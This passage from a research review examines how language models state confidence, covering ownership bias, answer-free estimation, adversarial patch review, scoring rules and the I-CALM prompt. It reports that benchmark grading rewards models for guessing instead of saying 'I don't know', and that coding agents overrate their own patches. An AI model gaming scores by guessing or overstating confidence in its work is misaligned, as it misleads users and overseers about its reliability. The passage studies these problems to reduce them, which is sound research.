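| P(True) | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.098 | 0.158 |
| Percentage | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Phrase | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.261 | 0.268 |

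Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias". If the models were mainly trying to agree with the user, one would expect the opposite. But the prompts also differ in wording, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the answer's position.

The size of the effect varied greatly across models. For the larger Llama model, moving the answer lowered the ECE by only 0.020 with percentages and 0.025 with phrases. For the larger Qwen3 model, the reductions were 0.347 and 0.436. For GPT-5.2, the one commercial model tested, they ranged from 0.077 to 0.113, depending on the method.

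### How much of the improvement is only lower confidence

Only one of the four options on each question is correct, so a calibrated model's confidence should average 25% per option, or 100% per question. The models' confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's turn. With confidence this high, almost any reduction would improve the ECE.

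A model that always stated 25% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. With the answer in the user's turn, the average Brier score was worse than that for P(True) (0.208) and percentages (0.352), and slightly better for phrases (0.181).

The paper gives no AUROC, but its Brier scores allow a rough check. As shown earlier, a uniform reduction of s improves the score by 2s × gap − s². Replacing the gap with the ECE, which is at least as large, gives the most that such a reduction could achieve. For the larger Qwen3 model with percentages, this is 2 × 0.354 × 0.676 − 0.354² = 0.353, and the actual improvement was 0.354. Repeating the calculation for each model gives these averages:

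| Method | Actual improvement in Brier score | Most that a uniform reduction could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.088 | 0.085 |
| Percentage | 0.195 | 0.191 |
| Phrase | 0.252 | 0.189 |

Lower confidence alone could therefore explain nearly all of the average improvement for P(True) and percentages, although individual models did better or worse than the calculation predicts. The improvement for phrases is too large to be explained by a uniform reduction in confidence, so moving the answer may have helped the models separate right options from wrong ones.

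Two thirds of that excess comes from the two Qwen3 models, whose Brier scores of 0.060 and 0.064 are hard to believe. Scores that low require confidence that separates right options from wrong ones very well, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no clear general difference in confidence between the two. Encouragingly, their charts do show one group of wrong options that received close to 0% confidence in the user's turn and up to 60% in the assistant's.

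The bias also appeared on other tasks, where the models judged a single answer instead of four options. The average reduction in ECE was 0.080 to 0.142 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, 0.063 to 0.080 on TruthfulQA, and 0.063 to 0.181 on MMLU questions without the options. These results don't include an AUROC either.

Better evidence on discrimination comes from computer code. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches, or sets of code changes, for real software problems and rate whether the patches were correct. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 when the patch appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation, 0.92 when it appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in a single reply. The models overrated wrong patches more than right ones.

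When a model rated another model's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even when the patches appeared in the assistant's turn. In related tests, stating who had written the code also made little difference. These results are hard to reconcile with the ownership experiment, where the effect was large even though the researchers had inserted every answer. The difference may arise because a long patch contains signs of who wrote it that a single-letter answer lacks.

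### Rating confidence before answering

Xu and colleagues removed the answer from the confidence prompt. In their persona tests, the models estimated their score on ten questions in one prompt and answered them in another. They call this answer-free confidence estimation, and they also tested it without personas. If a model estimates seven and gets five right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on that batch.

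The researchers compared this with a plain prompt for an answer and a confidence figure, and with a "quiz" prompt, which had the model answer ten questions and then estimate how many it had got right. The quiz prompt is the fairer comparison because it also produces one estimate for every ten questions. The table gives the ECE, averaged over physics, chemistry and biology. The high-school and college questions come from MMLU, and the expert questions come from GPQA, written by people who have doctorates or are studying for them.

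| Model | Difficulty | Plain | Quiz | Answer-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | High school | 0.120 | 0.098 | 0.101 |
| GPT-4o | College | 0.201 | 0.157 | 0.139 |
| GPT-4o | Expert | 0.373 | 0.281 | 0.157 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | High school | 0.247 | 0.352 | 0.159 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | College | 0.257 | 0.306 | 0.094 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Expert | 0.491 | 0.502 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3 70B | High school | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
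| Llama 3 70B | College | 0.214 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Llama 3 70B | Expert | 0.425 | 0.386 | 0.168 |

The method helped most on the expert questions, where the models were most overconfident. The paper reports that it cut GPT-4o's average ECE by 58.4%, but its table swaps the averages of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4o's average actually fell from 0.232 to 0.132, or 43%.

GPT-4o lowered its confidence more when the questions were harder. On expert chemistry, where it got about 38% right, its estimate fell from 69% with the quiz prompt to 51%. Its estimate stayed at 88% on college physics and above 99% on high-school biology. By contrast, SteerConf's "very cautious" instruction lowered GPT-3.5's confidence substantially on every question set.

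The method can cause underconfidence on easy questions. Llama 3's ECE on college biology rose from 0.014 with the plain prompt to 0.171 without answers. It got 90% of these questions right, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.10 of the 0.171. Claude 3 Sonnet's ECE on the same subject rose from 0.042 to 0.171.

Some of the figures are also imprecise, because a set of 100 questions yields only ten estimates. When Xu and colleagues used batches of five questions, GPT-4o's answer-free ECE on high-school physics rose from 0.147 to 0.220, slightly worse than the quiz prompt's 0.213. In a further test on 100 SimpleQA questions, they report an ECE of 0.06 for GPT-4o. This is impossible, because its confidence was 25% and its accuracy 36%, which puts the ECE at 0.11 or more. Even 0.11 would be much better than the plain prompt's 0.56.

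The biggest drawback is that an estimate for ten questions doesn't show which answers to check. Asking about one question at a time would help, but an estimate made in advance can't reflect what the model then writes. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before answering, which estimates whether the model can solve the problem, from confidence afterwards, which estimates whether that particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem on 60% of attempts, its best advance estimate is 60%, whether or not the next attempt contains a mistake.

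### Confidence before and after, one question at a time

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared models' estimates before and after answering individual questions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 first estimated their chance of solving a problem, and were told not to solve it. They then answered it in a separate request. In a third prompt, Kale showed them the question and their answer, labeled "Your answer", and asked for the probability that the answer was correct.

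| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | TriviaQA | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | TriviaQA | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
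| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Confidence estimates were mostly better after answering than before, especially for Claude on mathematics, where its earlier estimates had been no better than chance. On logic puzzles, however, Claude became less calibrated and worse at identifying its mistakes. Kale limited replies to 450 tokens, which may have cut off some longer solutions and made those failures easier to spot afterwards.

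*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) added five open models and used nine datasets. Confidence was again generally better after answering than before, but most of the gains were modest. In mathematics, the average AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for the two commercial models and from 0.59 to 0.62 for the open ones.

These results weaken the case for asking in advance, at least for someone who wants to know which answers to check. If they need the answer anyway, having the model judge it afterward takes only one more short request. An advance estimate is most useful for deciding whether to attempt a task, or whether to send it to a stronger model.

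### Agents told to look for bugs

A reviewer can also judge a finished answer by trying to find fault with it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* with coding agents, which are models that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The agents attempted 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then reviewed each patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. The reviewer could read the code but not run it.

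The standard prompt asked the reviewer to assess the proposed patch. The adversarial prompt told it that its job, before giving an estimate, was "to find problems", such as unusual cases the patch didn't handle.

| Model | Tasks solved | ECE, standard | ECE, adversarial | AUROC, standard | AUROC, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
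| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

One task was to make a new book identifier available in search results. The standard reviewer saw a plausible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer found that another function would leave the identifier out of the results. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the prompt lowered confidence more for failed patches than for successful ones. GPT's confidence fell by about the same amount on both, 12 percentage points on failed patches and 11 on successful ones. Rescaling the standard estimates with a curve fitted to past results gave an ECE of 0.01, far better than the adversarial prompt's 0.30. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This suggests that Gemini and Claude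 found real faults, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

The adversarial reviews cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, because the agents took nearly twice as many steps. Their estimates also remained poor, with Brier scores of 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Always stating the model's overall success rate would have scored better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

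The researchers also asked for estimates before any agent had attempted the task. The AUROC was slightly higher than in the standard reviews for all three models (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64), but again the differences could be due to chance. Gemini's advance estimates averaged 99%, so estimating without a finished answer to review did not make it cautious.

### Why models overrate finished answers

Each of these methods addresses a different possible cause of overconfidence. Putting the answer in the user's turn should help if models favor text they wrote. Asking in advance should help if models try to justify an answer once they have given it. Asking the model to search for bugs should help if it otherwise looks mainly for evidence that an answer is right.

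The idea that models favor their own output has some support beyond the ownership experiment. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented seven models with counterarguments to their answers. The models changed their answers more often when a counterargument was labelled as their own earlier output, by 7.1 percentage points on average. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models correct some errors in outside text that they leave alone in their own. But its test of models' natural mistakes included only errors that the models had already failed to correct in their own text, so some difference between the two conditions was guaranteed.

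Models may also accept their own mistakes because those mistakes look plausible to them, regardless of who appears to have made them. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B endorsed 98% of its right answers to trivia questions and 68% of its wrong ones. It was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers had planted, and better still when those answers were less plausible. A model's own wrong answer is one it preferred to the alternatives, so it should be among the hardest to reject. Plausibility can't explain why a model rates the same option differently in a different turn, but it may explain why models struggle to find their own errors even in a new conversation.

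A preference for their own work doesn't explain the coding agents' overconfidence well either. The standard reviewers saw the patch presented as somebody else's proposal, and GPT still estimated an average 73% chance that a patch worked, when only 35% did. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches higher than Gemini's (74% against 51%), but Gemini rated GPT's patches higher than its own (91% against 72%).

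The evidence for commitment is mixed. The answer-free results fit it, but in Kale's *Beyond Calibration*, confidence generally fell after the model answered, even when the answer was wrong. In a sample of errors that contained invented facts, confidence fell from 84% to 76%.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) measured commitment more directly. Models answered a question and stated their confidence. Later, they saw the answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that did not reason first, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for confidence stated in phrases and 0.20 for confidence stated in numbers, compared with 0.02 for token probabilities. Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect a model's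 readiness to stand by its answer, but this doesn't show that answering raises the model's confidence.

The model also seems to form this judgment before anyone asks for it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied Gemma's activations and found information about its confidence at the token immediately after the answer. Copying the activations at that token from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the confidence the model then stated. This is evidence against the idea that models start to justify an answer only when asked how sure they are.

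The coding agents' behaviour best fits the explanation that models look for confirming evidence. Kaddour and colleagues observed that standard reviewers noted a patch's good features and rarely tried to show that it was wrong. The adversarial prompt changed this, and for Gemini and Claude it seems to have exposed some real faults. But the reviewers still overestimated the success rate by 20 to 40 percentage points, even though the prompt presented the patch as someone else's work and explicitly told them to find problems.

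## Stating the cost of a wrong answer and allowing "I don't know"

A prompt can also state how many points a wrong answer loses and allow the model to say "I don't know". The model can then work out how sure it needs to be before answering by comparing the expected score from answering with the score for "I don't know". An unspecified threat of punishment doesn't allow this comparison.

### How scoring rewards guessing

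*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess partly because the tests developers use reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades the responses, and under its grading instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with invented facts.

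Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60 and makes no mistakes. If it guesses, it scores 70 on average and makes 30 mistakes. A developer who chooses between models by score will therefore choose the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never gives the best expected score under this kind of grading. They claim that such grading helps explain why trained models still guess, which is plausible, but they don't test the claim by training models under different scoring rules.

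### Stating a confidence threshold

One proposal is to state a confidence threshold t and a scoring rule in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points.

The penalty follows from the threshold. If the model's chance of being right is p and a mistake costs k points, then:

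Expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × k

Answering and abstaining should be equally good at the threshold, so the expected score for answering should be zero when p = t. This gives t = (1 − t) × k, so k = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but that penalty would make answering worthwhile at 67%. With a threshold of 75%, the guessing model in the example would have an expected score of 70 − 3 × 30 = −20 points, while the abstaining one would still score 60.

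Some school exams already deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want language model tests to state the deduction as well, because otherwise no single model can do best at every penalty. A model that often abstains has an advantage when the penalty is high but not when it is low. If the question states how confident a model should be before answering, a single model could do well at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. The researchers call this ability behavioral calibration and leave open whether existing models have it.

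### The I-CALM prompt

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested announced payoffs as a way to change the behavior of existing models. Their prompt has three parts:

- **Payoffs.** A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and "I don't know" earns 0.4.
- **Confidence.** The model has to give its confidence in its answer as a number from 0 to 1.
- **Principles.** Five general rules tell the model to be truthful, treat topics with humility, assume nothing without evidence, take responsibility for its words, and honor reason and clarity.

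Unlike the proposal from Kalai and colleagues, this prompt doesn't state a threshold. The model would have to work it out from the payoffs. If a right answer earns a, a wrong one loses b and abstaining earns g, answering is better when:

p × a − (1 − p) × b > g

Rearranging gives p > (b + g)/(a + b). When a is 1, b is 1 and g is 0.4, the threshold is 1.4/2, or 70%. The formula from Kalai and colleagues is the special case in which a is 1 and g is 0.

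The prompt also tells the model to say "I don't know" if it "truly" doesn't know. This differs from the rule the payoffs imply. A model with a 60% chance of being right does know something, but the payoffs still favor abstaining.

### Testing whether a model abstains on the right questions

A model can reduce its mistakes simply by answering less often. To find out whether it abstains on the right questions, Zong and colleagues also ask for a best guess whenever it says "I don't know". They then grade every answer and guess, and calculate:

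Targeting score = abstention rate on wrong answers − abstention rate on right answers

With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini abstained on 63.6% of the questions where its answer or guess was wrong and 19.2% of those where it was right. Its targeting score, the difference between these rates, was 0.444. A model that abstained at random would score 0, and one that abstained on exactly the questions it would get wrong would score 1. Counting each "I don't know" as a hedge gives GPT-5 mini an AUROC of 0.72.

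The main test used PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The researchers compared I-CALM with asking the question alone, adding only permission to say "I don't know", and filtering answers by stated confidence. For the filtering, they asked for answers with confidence figures but announced no payoffs or principles. They then kept the highest-confidence answers, matching the number I-CALM gave.

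| Model | Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | 0.044 |
| GPT-5 mini | Bare permission | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.345 |
| GPT-5 mini | Confidence ranking | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.482 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.444 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain question | 99.9% | 44.4% | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Bare permission | 70.4% | 32.5% | 0.306 |
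| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Confidence ranking | 70.6% | 33.0% | 0.328 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 0.380 |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain question | 96.3% | 68.3% | 0.048 |
| Llama 3 8B | Bare permission | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.006 |
| Llama 3 8B | Confidence ranking | 44.7% | 57.1% | 0.275 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 0.490 |

(An appendix lists GPT-5 mini under the identifier of GPT-5.5, so there is some doubt about which model produced its results.)

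Allowing "I don't know" on its own affected models very differently. Llama answered only about 30 of the 14,267 questions, while Gemini answered most of them. Prompt writers therefore can't assume that this line will work the same way on another model.

I-CALM improved the targeting score by an average of 28.7% over confidence ranking, the strongest baseline that answered the same number of questions. The score was 8% lower for GPT-5 mini, 16% higher for Gemini and 78% higher for Llama, so most of the average gain comes from Llama, the oldest and weakest model. I-CALM also had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the plain request for confidence in all three models. For GPT-5 mini, it fell from 0.172 to 0.104.

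A second test used SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the difficult factual questions in SimpleQA. I-CALM again did much better than confidence ranking for Llama (0.273 against 0.061) and about equally well for Gemini (0.092 against 0.084). For GPT-5 mini it did much worse (0.108 against 0.225). GPT-5 mini answered 74% of the questions under I-CALM, and 87.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with 87.3% with the plain question.

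Confidence ranking requires someone to choose a cutoff. The researchers set it to match I-CALM, but a user with no graded answers wouldn't know where to set it if the model is overconfident.

### Which parts of the prompt matter

Zong and colleagues removed each part of the prompt in turn for GPT-5 mini on PopQA:

| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
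| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

Asking for a confidence figure had the largest effect on how often the model answered. Without it, GPT-5 mini answered only a quarter of the questions, about as many as when the prompt simply allowed "I don't know". Giving a number may let the model express slight doubt without saying "I don't know".

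For Gemini and Llama, adding the five principles to a prompt that already had payoffs and a confidence request gave the largest single improvement in targeting. When the researchers tried the principles one at a time on GPT-5 mini, the rule against assumptions without evidence produced the largest drop in the error rate on questions the model answered, from 41.8% to 36.5%. All five together reduced it to 35.5%. But with that rule alone, the share of wrong answers over all questions, including the forced guesses, rose from 55.5% to 61.4%.

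These comparisons don't show that each part of the prompt helps the model recognize its mistakes, because the targeting score also depends on how often the model abstains. A model that answers everything or nothing always scores 0, even if its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. When Zong and colleagues plotted GPT-5 mini's error rate against its abstention rate, the different versions of the prompt fell close to a single curve. Much of the prompt's effect on this model may therefore come from moving it to a more useful abstention rate.

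### Whether the payoffs set the threshold

If a model answers only when its chance of being right is above 70%, more than 70% of its answers should be right. Under I-CALM, only 64.5% of GPT-5 mini's answers on PopQA were right, along with 67.8% of Gemini's and 48.5% of Llama's. Under the announced payoffs, all three would have scored higher by saying "I don't know" to every question. That would have earned 5,707 points, compared with GPT-5 mini's 4,823. A model that never answers is useless to a user, so the result mainly shows that the models weren't maximizing the score in the prompt.

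Overconfidence could explain this even if the models applied the rule correctly. But the researchers also varied the payoffs, and GPT-5 mini hardly responded to the threshold they implied. The reward for a right answer was always 1 point:

| Penalty | Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Answered, without principles | Answered, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 20% | 76.7% | 66.0% |
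| 0 | 0.4 | 40% | 76.4% | 67.7% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 60% | 73.5% | 62.5% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 80% | 73.7% | 67.2% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% | 58.9% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 70% | 68.9% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 80% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% | 60.5% |

With no penalty, raising the threshold from 20% to 80% barely changed the answer rate under the full prompt. The model's confidence figures ranged widely, so it should have answered far fewer questions at the higher threshold. The answer rates in the two rows with a threshold of 80% also differ by eight points, although the best policy is the same in both. GPT-5 mini seems to have reacted to whether there was a penalty or reward, not to its size. Without the principles, and with a penalty of 1, it answered 84.8% of the questions when there was no reward for abstaining and 68.8% when the reward was 0.2 points. Raising the reward to 0.8 points lowered the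 rate by only another four points.

More extreme payoffs confirm this. With a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, the model should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but 42.5% of its answers were wrong. A reward of 40 points for abstaining did have a large effect. The reward was far more than any right answer could earn, so the best policy was never to answer, but GPT-5 mini still answered 68% of the questions it could get right.

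### Whether confidence drives abstention

A model could abstain for reasons unrelated to its confidence, for example because a question resembles others that people often decline to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four phases, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice with four options.

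In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option and rescaled it to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. They also showed each model its answer again and asked it to pick one of ten confidence phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The option to abstain couldn't have influenced either measure, because the prompt didn't include it.

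The second phase added abstention as a fifth option. The prompt said that some questions might have no correct answer, which was untrue, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text or the question's wording. A rise of ten percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstention by about twelve points. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. This figure was 74% for DeepSeek, 68% for Qwen 80B and 38% for Gemma 3 27B. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

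Abstaining based on confidence doesn't guarantee good targeting. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it answered. Assuming its answers would otherwise have been the same in both phases, it abstained on about 63% of the questions it got wrong and 53% of those it got right, for a targeting score of only 0.10.

The third phase changed the model's internal activations directly, which required an open model, Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues took 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence. They subtracted the average activations for the low-confidence group from those for the high-confidence group, then added or subtracted the difference while Gemma answered 500 other questions. At the strongest settings, Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions when steered toward low confidence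 and 7.0% when steered toward high confidence, compared with about 28% without steering. The accuracy of its answers changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

This is strong evidence that the activations the researchers changed control abstention, but weaker evidence that those activations represent confidence in the answer. They defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and that of the abstention option, so their method may have captured a tendency to abstain as well as doubt about the answer. They estimate that shifts in confidence account for 67% of the effect, but they measure those shifts with the same two probabilities. Because Gemma always chose the most probable option, those probabilities largely determined whether it abstained. The second phase avoids this problem because its confidence measures were taken before the model could abstain, but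 it shows only a correlation.

The phrases and the token probabilities each helped predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for the other. The phrases were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the token probabilities. The models therefore abstained partly because of a judgment that is a weak guide to whether they are right. Still, their decisions were more consistent with their stated confidence than those of the small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, which answered or passed almost regardless of the number they gave.

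### Whether models follow an instructed threshold

The fourth phase comes closest to the proposal from Kalai and colleagues. The prompt told the model to privately estimate its chance of being right, answer if the estimate was above a stated threshold, and otherwise choose a fifth option, which was to ask an all-knowing model for advice. The researchers varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

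All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but none followed it exactly. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's choices, using its token-based confidence from the first phase. The middle column below gives the threshold at which a model with 80% confidence was equally likely to answer or abstain, before adjusting for the question's difficulty. The last column, calculated from each curve's slope, shows how far the threshold had to rise at a fixed confidence to increase abstention from 20% to 80%.

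| Model | Even chance of abstaining at 80% confidence | Rise in threshold needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 80% | 0 points |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 86 points |
| Qwen 80B | 67% | 81 points |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 109 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 46 points |

GPT-4o was far too cautious at this level of confidence. With a threshold of 46%, it should always have answered, but it abstained half of the time. DeepSeek looks almost perfect in the middle column, and the researchers describe it as well calibrated. But its abstention rate rose so gradually with the threshold that going from a threshold of 0% to 100% would not have raised it from 20% to 80%. Raising the threshold by ten points made GPT-4o's answers more accurate by only about one percentage point.

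The wording of the instruction also mattered. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions at every threshold below 80%. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%, so the table shows Gemma's results with a favorable prompt. No answer could qualify at that threshold, but with seven of the 20 paraphrases, Gemma abstained on 80% of the questions or fewer.

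## How overconfidence and the effect of prompts change with the task

A prompt that lowers a model's stated confidence improves calibration only where the model is overconfident, and on some tasks models are underconfident. Michael and colleagues, from Berkeley and the University of Southern California, compared eleven models on six sets of questions in a preregistered study. Their prompts asked for "an honest reflection" of how likely each answer was to be correct. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to give a probability for every option, which made them consider the alternatives, much as Top-K prompting does.

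### Overconfident on logic, underconfident on reading

The table shows the study's results averaged over the eleven models. The last column shows what would happen if a prompt lowered every stated confidence by 10 percentage points and left the answers unchanged.

| Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | Gap after a 10-point cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems from a law school entrance test (LSAT-AR) | 58.6% | 84.0% | 25.4 | 15.4 |
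| Supplied answers, about half of them false (HaluEval) | 52.1% | 68.9% | 16.8 | 6.8 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 82.0% | 92.4% | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Lifespan estimates (LifeEval) | 53.4% | 60.6% | 7.2 | −2.8 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 | −15.2 |
| Reading comprehension (SAT-EN) | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 | −22.4 |

(The study's headline figures, 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, are not the plain averages of the six sets, which are 80% and 73%.)

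The cut would almost eliminate the average gap on trivia. On the hard logic problems it would remove less than half of the overconfidence, and on the easy reading comprehension questions it would nearly double the underconfidence. By the earlier formula for a uniform shift, the Brier score would improve by 0.041 on the logic problems (0.1² − 2 × 0.1 × 0.254) and get worse by almost as much, 0.035, on reading comprehension (0.1² + 2 × 0.1 × 0.124).

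The average for the logic problems combines two groups of models. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and the two Gemini 2.5 models got 95% to 97% of the problems right, while the other seven got between 29% and 45%. The strong group averaged 94% confidence and 96% accuracy, so cutting its confidence by 10 points would have left it underconfident. The weak group averaged 78% confidence and 37% accuracy, a gap of 41 points. Both groups answered the same questions, so a prompt writer can't judge from the questions alone whether a model needs to be more cautious. These figures are based on only 86 problems, because the researchers dropped any question that a model failed to answer in the required format.

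On HaluEval, unlike the other sets, the models rated answers that the researchers supplied instead of answering the questions themselves. The prompt described each answer as the model's own earlier answer. Models tend to rate an answer higher when it appears to be theirs, which may have added to the overconfidence. Confidence ranged from 54% for o3 to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.

### LifeEval

Logic problems and reading passages differ in much more than difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues wrote LifeEval, a set of 808 questions about how long people live. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25 and asks how old he will be when he dies. The model also gives its confidence that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age.

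Nobody has to wait for the man to die, because the researchers calculate the probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. For a person of a given sex who has reached age a, a guess of k and a margin of r years:

True probability = Σ S(i) × q(i), for every age i from k − r to k + r

Here S(i) is the chance of living from age a to age i, and q(i) is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Suppose a man has reached 89 and the model guesses that he will die at 90, with a margin of one year. With invented death rates of 16% at 89, 18% at 90 and 20% at 91, the sum is 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.18 + 0.84 × 0.82 × 0.20, or about 45%. A model that states 60% is overconfident by 15 points. Ordinary tests can't measure overconfidence on a single question, because the answer is either right or wrong.

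With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The probability rose by 82 points between the hardest and easiest questions, while confidence rose by only 46.

Michael and colleagues divided the models into five reasoning models, which developers market as working through a problem before they answer, and six chat models:

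| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of their guesses | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Effect of difficulty on overconfidence | 0.168 | 0.732 |

The two groups guessed almost equally well, close to the 56.8% that perfect guesses would have scored, but they differed in their confidence. The last row is the slope of a line relating overconfidence to difficulty, where difficulty is one minus the success rate of the best possible guess. A slope of 0 means that difficulty has no effect on overconfidence. For a model that always guesses well, a slope of 1 means that its confidence stays the same regardless of difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and stated 80% confidence on average, whereas DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053.

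Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, the researchers found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. They found almost none in the replies from Claude Sonnet 4 itself or Claude Sonnet 3.7. Those two models still had ECEs of only 0.063 and 0.040, so memorization can't be the main reason for their results.

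The advantage of reasoning models was also narrower than the LifeEval results suggest. On the trivia, science and reading sets, their average ECE was within 0.03 of the other models'. On reading comprehension, o3 was right 98% of the time but only 76% confident.

### Why confidence changes too little

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people become more overconfident as questions get harder and can be underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy.

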